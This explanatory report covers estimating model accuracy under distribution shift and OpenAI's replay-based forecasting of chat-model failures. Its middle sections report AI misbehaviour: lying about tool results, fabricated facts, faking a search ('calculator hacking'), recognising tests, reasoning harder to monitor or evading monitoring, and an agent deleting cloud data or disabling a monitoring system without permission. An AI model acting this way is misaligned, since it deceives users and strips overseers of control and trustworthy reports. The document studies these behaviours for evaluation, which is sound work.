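On ImageNetV2, the agreement line had *a* = 0.972 and *b* = −0.274. It predicted accuracies of 74.2% for the best model and 45.4% for AlexNet, which were 2.0 and 1.4 points too high. A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on eight shifts where the linear relationship held, and about 5 points on the tissue slides and a set of wildlife photographs, where the relationship did not hold. ATC was wrong by about 12 points on both the slides and the photographs.

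The assessor can check whether agreement follows a line and distrust the estimate if it does not. On the tissue slides, the fitted line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement between pairs. However, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when models learn a misleading cue, the relation can curve and agreement can exceed accuracy, which could make an estimate too optimistic.

Someone with only one model can save copies of it at different stages of training and compare them. In two trials by Baek and colleagues, accuracy estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

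Agreement between models can't simply replace accuracy, because models make some of the same mistakes. Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, treated the majority vote of three networks as the correct answer when testing one of them on handwritten digits. The estimated accuracy was about 98.5% and the true accuracy about 96%, so the vote missed more than half of the failures. A second method, which flagged outputs that broke a set of rules, gave an estimate of about 92%. This estimate was further from the true accuracy, but underestimating reliability is usually safer than overestimating it.

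### Recent results and language models

By 2026, newer methods had reduced these errors but not removed them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared methods on 18 image shifts. Their own method, FRAP, blends the tested model's predictions with those of a broadly trained image-and-text model, and uses the blend in place of the correct answer. Five of the methods did as follows:

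| Method | Average error (points) | Range over the 18 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.8 | 3.7–23.6 |
| Disagreement between two models | 14.9 | 6.0–31.3 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0–22.1 |
| ATC, using highest probability | 8.5 | 2.5–19.5 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 2.1–12.4 |

Li and colleagues did not include the agreement-on-the-line method. They also tested partly trained models, which may explain why ATC did worse than in 2022, since Baek and colleagues had found ATC inaccurate for weak models. When Li and colleagues replaced the second model's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, so the second model contributed less than one would expect from FRAP's design.

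An accuracy estimate with an error of 6.5 points can reveal a fall from 90% to 60%, but it cannot show whether a system fails on 2% or 4% of cases.

Another approach is to train an estimator on examples of shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes one that predicts a model's performance from measurements of how the new data differ from the model's training data. Such an estimator may fail on kinds of shift that its training examples did not include. Garg and colleagues found this with a simpler version, which they fitted to shifts involving familiar types of object. On unfamiliar types, its estimates were wrong by 13.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 for ATC, which needed no such fitting.

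Some of these methods also work for language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that language models further trained on question answering followed one accuracy line, even when they started from different base models, and that the agreement line closely matched it. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict whether an answer is correct, using the language model's uncertainty as it writes. Averaging these predictions gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks that the classifier was not trained on.

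A program can compare the answers to these tasks. Two chat assistants, however, can give the same advice in different words, or use nearly the same words and differ on one important fact, so even measuring their agreement requires judgement. Confidence is also hard to measure. It can be estimated from the probabilities that a language model gives to each next piece of text, but *Trust in One Round* (2026) describes such measures as poorly calibrated and brittle under distribution shift.

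*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests an alternative based on agreement. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities. However, its mathematical guarantee no longer applies once the data shift. For agents, stated confidence may be of little help, as it was for the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests.

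### Why no method works for every shift

If the relation between inputs and answers changes while the inputs look the same, unlabelled data can't show it. Suppose a shop's fraud model approves every order of a certain kind:

- In March, 1,000 such orders arrive and 990 are genuine, so the model is right 99% of the time.
- In April, 1,000 identical-looking orders arrive but 600 come from thieves with stolen cards, so the model is right 40% of the time.

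The inputs, decisions and confidence are the same in both months. Importance weighting would give every order a weight of 1, the same share of orders would fall below any confidence threshold, and any group of models would agree as often as before. Every method would therefore still estimate 99% accuracy in April.

Garg and colleagues proved that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift between the two also determines how the new inputs relate to their correct answers.

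Unlabelled inputs may not be enough to determine a model's error rate, even when they visibly change. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection whenever a patient has a fever. Among 1,000 test patients, 80 of the 100 with the infection have a fever, and so do 90 of the 900 without it. The model misses 20 infections and wrongly diagnoses 90, so its error rate is 11%. In use, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%. If patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be infected as before, this is covariate shift and the error rate is 18%. If the infection has become more common, but infected and uninfected patients are each as likely to have a fever as before, this is label shift and the error rate is 13%. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so the assessor has to know something about the hospital to choose between them.

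The correct answer to a language model's prompt may depend on information outside the text. For example, the right answer to "Can I still file my tax return on time?" depends on the date, which the question does not give. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that shifts in such unobserved variables can distort evaluations that adjust only for changes in the text.

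### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent data with earlier data and alerts staff when the two differ by more than a chosen amount. Rahman and Tabassum used one in their lending experiment. For numbers such as income, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of borrowers below that value in the two periods. If 30% of last year's borrowers earned less than $40,000 and 45% of this year's do, the gap at $40,000 is 0.15. For categories, such as the purpose of a loan, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if every category keeps the same share and grows as the shares move apart. They averaged each measure over the relevant columns, then averaged the two results.

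A high score doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. If a lender starts to attract more people with secure jobs, its data will shift, but its predictions may become more accurate. Rahman and Tabassum's rule therefore checks real outcomes before it recalibrates on the previous year's results, but a lender that makes five-year loans would not have all of those results yet.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for raising false alarms when a shift does no harm. False alarms also occur by chance. If staff test 50 columns every day and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect two or three a day and may start to ignore the alarms. Real but harmless shifts may also be common for chat assistants. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found significant differences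 in users' requests over time, between groups of users and between places.

Testing for harm directly is better. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that should sound only when performance has worsened by more than a tolerated amount, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm. A stricter limit generally delays the detection of real problems. Even a very sensitive alarm would miss the change in the fraud example if it monitored only inputs and outputs.

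### Checking a random sample

An assessor can avoid assumptions about the shift by having people check a random sample of outputs. Suppose they check 400 outputs from the past month and find 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 20 / 400, or 5%, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021

The estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 points. The margin is almost the same whether the system produced 40,000 outputs that month or 40 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

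Checking a sample of answers gives a reliable estimate of the error rate only if the sample is random and the checkers judge the answers correctly. If they find 20 errors in 400 answers but miss a third of the errors, the sample contains 30, and the true rate is nearer 7.5% than 5%. A random sample also provides little information about rare failures or small groups. If 2% of a chat assistant's answers concern medicines, a sample of 400 will contain only about eight of them.

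Confidence scores can make the estimate more precise without more checks. Suppose 20% of outputs have low confidence and an error rate of 20%, while the rest have an error rate of 1.25%. The overall rate is again 5%. If staff check 200 outputs from each group and weight the results by each group's share of use, the margin of error falls from 2.1 points to 1.7. This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because staff check outputs from both groups. If the scores are useless, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

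An automated grader can also judge many outputs while people check a small sample to correct its bias. *PRECISE* (2026) describes a test of this method on a search service, where engineers had only a few days to check results before launch. They compared the existing service with two ways of rewriting users' searches. The method identified the best of the three, and a later trial with a limited number of real users confirmed the choice.

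Checking only the answers that users complain about can give a very wrong estimate of the error rate. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and 5,000 are wrong. Users report 100 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 40 correct ones. Staff who check all 140 complaints will find that 71% were justified, but the assistant's error rate is 5%. Dividing the 100 confirmed errors by 100,000 answers gives 0.1%, a fiftieth of the true rate. If the company then makes its report button easier to find, complaints may double even though the assistant hasn't changed.

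Complaints are still useful for finding faults that affect some users much more than others, as Anthropic's server faults did. Staff can then measure how often such a fault occurs by drawing a random sample from the affected servers.

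## Replaying past use to forecast a new model's failures

Checking a random sample of outputs after release gives an error rate only once users have encountered the errors. A developer replacing an older chat assistant can count the new model's failures before release by giving it recorded conversations from the old one.

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the company's ChatGPT models and compares the forecast failure rates with the rates after release.

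### The five steps

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for judging each one, then calculate the share of replies that show each. These shares are the forecasts.
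5. After release, judge a sample of the new model's real replies in exactly the same way and compare the results.

Suppose someone asked the old assistant three questions about a tax form, and the sample includes the second question. The new model receives the first question, the old assistant's answer and the second question, then writes its own answer to the second.

The sampled conversations already contain the operational profile, so nobody has to list the kinds of task or guess how common each one is.

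Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to identify misbehaviour. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for those.

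### Forecasts and actual rates

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

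These figures are less impressive than they look, because many failure rates hardly change from one release to the next. Copying the rates for GPT-5.2 would have predicted the published rates for GPT-5.4 about as well as the simulation did. The copied rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with the published ones, compared with about 0.88 for the simulated forecasts, and both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

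Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as their main test, and the simulation did not win it. They scored each forecast as

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of failures among *N* real replies. A lower score means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

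Six of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
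| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average score depends mostly on the common failures. The simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been left out of the average. If lying about tools had been left out instead, where the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise, it would have trailed by more than twice as much. The result depends too much on single categories to show which method is better.

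The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Chance doesn't explain the miss, because in the GPT-5.2 sample of about 200,000 conversations, the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the actual rate to about 70.

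The simulation did better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues made these predictions by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. They also tested predictions from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers only nine categories of forbidden content, in which 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three changes of model. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where its prompts never produced a failure and so gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

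Before a release, a developer has only the forecast to go on, and so needs to know how often a large forecast change comes true. In the published rates for those nine categories, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them. That is accurate enough to justify a closer look at a category before release, but in one of the two misses the simulation forecast that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, and it rose.

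The same caution applies to the comparison with copied rates. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but copied rates are bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories in which the rate changed less.

Williams and colleagues also revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a second set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic and one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat the rival method, Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13), but the second did (*p* = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found an error that had weakened Challenging Prompts, and correcting it raised the second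 *p*-value to 0.047. They therefore do not count the corrected result as confirmation.

### Searching for new kinds of failure

The third step is to look for problems that nobody has listed yet. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. However, they ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking was easy to find because its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour across the releases.

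For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 real conversations. They found no such behaviour, but the conclusion depends on the search catching every failure that appears ten or more times. The evidence that it does is weak, because it comes from one success with a common failure.

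### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. The replay might use different software settings, for example, or a search tool might return different pages. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on its own users' conversations. That gave them three rates for each category:

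- *A*, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- *B*, from GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations
- *C*, from GPT-5.4 in real use

The difference between *A* and *B* comes from the conversations, because the model and the replay software are the same. The difference between *B* and *C* comes from the replay environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. The total error is the product of the two:

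*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

Suppose *A* is 10 failures per 100,000, *B* is 20 and *C* is 60. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of two and the environment for a factor of three, so the forecast is too low by a factor of six. If the environment had instead made failures look more common, the two errors would have partly cancelled.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the production environment. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

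This is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were consecutive models in the study, only months apart. A release that added a major new ability could change people's conversations much more.

People use even a single model differently from week to week. In the typical category, failure rates varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but they now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

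### Recognising a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a replay also has to avoid this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of transcript from GPT-5.2: real use, replays of its own conversations, and conventional tests. The conventional tests included SWE-bench, competition mathematics, and scenarios designed to elicit cheating or deception.

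The researchers gave the transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified 5.4% of the real transcripts as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and 99–100% of the conventional tests. Most of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that the copies mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

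To check whether the model considered that it was being tested without being asked, Williams and colleagues also searched its written reasoning, the working notes it produces before a reply. Mentions of being under an alignment evaluation appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions). Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and between 0.8% and 76% of the conventional tests.

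This strong contrast is mainly with artificial tests. OpenAI notes that many of its evaluations already use real conversations and don't have this problem. The replays in this comparison also continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, another model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice the difference in style.

### Replaying the work of agents

A developer can replay many chats from their text alone. A coding agent, however, may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Those files and services have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

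Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent asked to open a file or contact a service, this simulator wrote the response. They gave it four kinds of help:

- the transcript of the original task
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

The original transcript lets the simulator reproduce tool failures such as a lost connection. This matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The transcript is less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one.

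The team used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model received a real and a simulated ending to each task and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A rate of 50% would mean the third model did no better than chance.

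A replay that fools another model may still give the wrong failure rates, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. According to OpenAI, the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The sample included only tasks for which the company still had the complete code.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't normally obtain a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

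Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave less accurate forecasts than replaying recent private conversations. For three models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

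Sheahan and Carroll extended the trial to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the actual rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate in the WildChat replays and in real use, so replaying old conversations can reveal a behavior that only a newer model has.

However, they are a poor guide to agents. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agent-related ones. The two figures may come from different ways of averaging.

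Outside researchers usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can't easily judge whether a model hid its doubts without knowing what they were.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. An OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Without the other companies' usage records, nobody can check these scores against actual failure rates.

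### What a replay leaves out

Each replay stops after one new reply. In real use, the person would respond, and a small mistake or a piece of flattery could lead the conversation somewhere the old model never took it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, possibly because they were counting failures that show up in a single reply. A slow build-up of emotional dependence would be harder to see from one reply.

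Old conversations also can't contain uses that don't exist yet. If a company adds a tool that books flights, no earlier user will have asked the assistant to book one, so replaying more old conversations won't help. Replaying also misses very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

Using the same grader for the replay and the real replies is a less obvious weakness. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. A close match therefore shows that the developer can predict the grader's verdicts, even if those verdicts are wrong.

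For misaligned behaviour, the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. According to the news site Transformer, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation much more often than Sol's. Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitorability. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

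Finally, OpenAI designed the method, owns the conversations, built the grader and published the results. Williams and colleagues report the unfavourable findings in detail, but the company's summary compares the simulation with a forecast of unchanged rates only for categories whose rates changed a lot. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure but does not mention the main test, which the simulation did not win.

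### Use since June 2026

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 violations of OpenAI's harassment policy per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also forecasts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a 30% fall in false claims of having completed a task. To reduce the effect of errors in the environment, OpenAI compared a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, which works if the errors affect both models equally. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

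The replay environment had improved by then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for forbidden content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large. Simulated coding tasks were somewhat easier to detect than before, and the judging model chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

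In those coding simulations, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff. The two results are not fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of Sol.

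Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. If OpenAI again relied on the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, the drop could be partly because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation too much since making its forecasts to compare them fairly with the actual rates, and it said it would prioritize such checks in future. GPT-5.4 remains the only release for which the company has published a check of forecasts it finalized before seeing the outcomes.

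No outside group appears to have replicated the results. The closest independent work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), from the digital bank Nubank, which simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before launch. Its engineers can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes and have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration this way. They use the simulation to reject bad versions early but still rely on results from real customers to decide what to deploy.

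## Updating a failure rate from operating records

Tests and replayed conversations give an assessor a starting belief about a system's failure rate. After release, operating records add evidence about that rate, and Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the starting belief. If the system has failed rarely or never, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the starting belief, so the assessor has to be able to defend it. The records largely determine the estimate once there have been hundreds of failures.

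### From a prior to a posterior

Imagine a driverless car with a safety monitor, a program that checks each move the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the monitor's failure rate can only be one in 10,000 decisions or one in 1,000, and an assessor considers the two equally likely. This starting belief is the prior. The monitor then makes 2,000 decisions without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is 81.9% at the lower rate and 13.5% at the higher one. The assessor multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

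0.5 × 0.819 / (0.5 × 0.819 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.86

The assessor should now be 86% confident in the lower rate. This updated belief is the posterior.

A real failure rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve instead of two numbers. The rule is the same. If the system fails *k* times in *n* independent decisions, the assessor multiplies the height of the curve at each possible rate *p* by

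*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and rescales the result. A uniform prior is a flat curve, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of the posterior is then (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 5 / 50,002, or about one failure in 10,000 decisions, and the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.3 and 2 in 10,000.

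A flat prior implies a 50% chance that the monitor is wrong more often than right, even though it may look neutral. Other priors give different answers. Beta priors, a common family, have the same effect as adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the record, so the posterior average becomes (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*). The table compares the flat, or uniform, prior, in which *a* and *b* are both 1, with two others. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, sets both to 0.5. The confident prior sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 99,999, as if the assessor had already seen 100,000 decisions with one failure.

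| Estimated failures per 10,000 decisions | No failures in 50,000 | 4 failures in 50,000 | 400 failures in 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Confident prior | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

After 400 failures the choice hardly matters, but with four or none the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

For rare events, the choice of prior can add years to the driving needed to support a claim about the failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, considered a fleet that has had one fatal accident. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no more than 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 950 million with the Jeffreys prior, a difference that comes only from the choice between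 two mathematically convenient priors.

### The least favourable prior

Few assessors could justify a full prior distribution for the failure rate, but they may be able to justify a single statement about it, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design target. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under assessment, so unjustified details of the prior can't increase the assessor's confidence.

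Suppose a company designs a car to have a hundredth of the death rate of human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. The claim to be supported is weaker, namely that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the car has had no fatal accidents, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It gives a 90% probability to the target rate itself, the worst rate at which the car still meets the target. It gives the other 10% to a rate just above the human one, because a car that barely fails the claim is the hardest to expose by testing. The resulting confidence is

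*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* is the target rate, *p* is the claimed limit and *n* is the number of miles without a death. To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs about

*n* = ln[(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9)] / (*p* − *ε*) = 0.747 / 0.0000000108 = 69 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the Bayesian requirement rises to 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's confidence level limits how often an unsafe car would pass the test, while the Bayesian confidence is the probability that this car is safe enough, given the assessor's prior.

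The method needs little testing when the target is modest. Given 90% prior confidence that a farm vehicle fails no more than once in 10,000 miles, about 830 failure-free miles support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 miles. Without the prior, the same claim would require about 3,000 failure-free miles.

The assessor has to justify the 90%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from simulation, from the record of similar systems, and from checks on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning. However, the target in their example is one death in about nine billion miles, and no driverless fleet has driven far enough to show that an earlier model met such a target. The researchers accept that how to justify such strong beliefs remains an open question. The calculation also can't support any claim stricter than the target, however far the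 car drives, because the assessor has justified no belief about lower rates.

After a single death, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles to allow for events such as a burst tyre. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets its target would then be almost perfect, so one death is very strong evidence that the car has missed the target. By their formula, the death raises the distance needed to claim human-level safety from 69 million miles to about 1.55 billion. With a lower limit of one in 10¹² miles, the distance would be about 920 million miles. The method is therefore cautious after a failure, but its answer depends on a limit that nobody can measure on the road.

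Assessors can also start from a stated confidence that a system has no chance of failing, or that it would pass a given number of tests. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists both starting points for neural networks.

The least favourable prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the highest average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues showed that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one of these questions to answer the other will be too optimistic.

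### Logs that don't distinguish false alarms from misses

A safety monitor fails if it intervenes when the planned move was safe (a false alarm) or allows an unsafe move (a missed danger). Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which type it was. Salako and Muhammad proved that an assessor with such a log can become too confident by adding the two types together and using the least favourable prior for the total, even though this method seems cautious.

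Recording the type takes work. If the monitor allows a move, later sensor data usually show whether the move was safe. If it brakes, a safe stop doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct the drive in simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

In Salako and Muhammad's main example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor runs without failure until the assessor is 95% confident in a slightly weaker limit, and then it fails once. The problem is to find how many more decisions without failure will restore the lost confidence.

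The paper has four theorems, one for each combination of two conditions. The log either gives the type of each failure or doesn't, and the assessor can justify a minimum possible rate either for each type or only for the total. Until the monitor fails, all four give the same confidence. If it fails after about 900 billion decisions, the answers are very different:

| Further clean decisions needed | Minimum rate only for the total | Minimum rate for each type |
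|---|---|---|
| Log records only "failure" | About 10 billion | About 10 billion |
| Log records "false alarm" or "miss" | No number is enough | About 10 trillion |

If the monitor makes ten decisions a second, one car would need about 32 years to make 10 billion decisions and about 32,000 years to make 10 trillion.

In one case, confidence cannot recover because the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate. A monitor that meets the target might then make only one type of error, such as misses, and never raise a false alarm. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% on such a monitor. A single false alarm rules it out, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero and no later success can restore it. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error (one in 10¹⁵ in the example), a false alarm from a good monitor is extremely unlikely but not impossible, and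 confidence can recover slowly. This contradiction does not arise if the log records only "failure".

To be cautious, an assessor who doesn't know the types can calculate the confidence for every possible split and use the lowest. The log with four failures requires five calculations, one for each possible number of false alarms from zero to four. To justify a minimum rate for each type, an assessor needs separate evidence about false alarms and misses. Salako and Muhammad point to sources such as a US field trial of vehicle safety systems, in which analysts distinguished false alerts from missed ones.

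These are mathematical results about the least confidence an assessor could justify. Salako and Muhammad did not apply them to a real fleet, and a less extreme prior would give a smaller gap. Salako and Muhammad also assume that whoever classifies the failures never makes a mistake. They prove that choosing the worst prior doesn't make up for information missing from the log.

Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that decisions are independent, which is doubtful when a monitor makes many of them in the same traffic. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long failure-free run could mean that the car was in easy conditions throughout.

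### Deploying a little at a time

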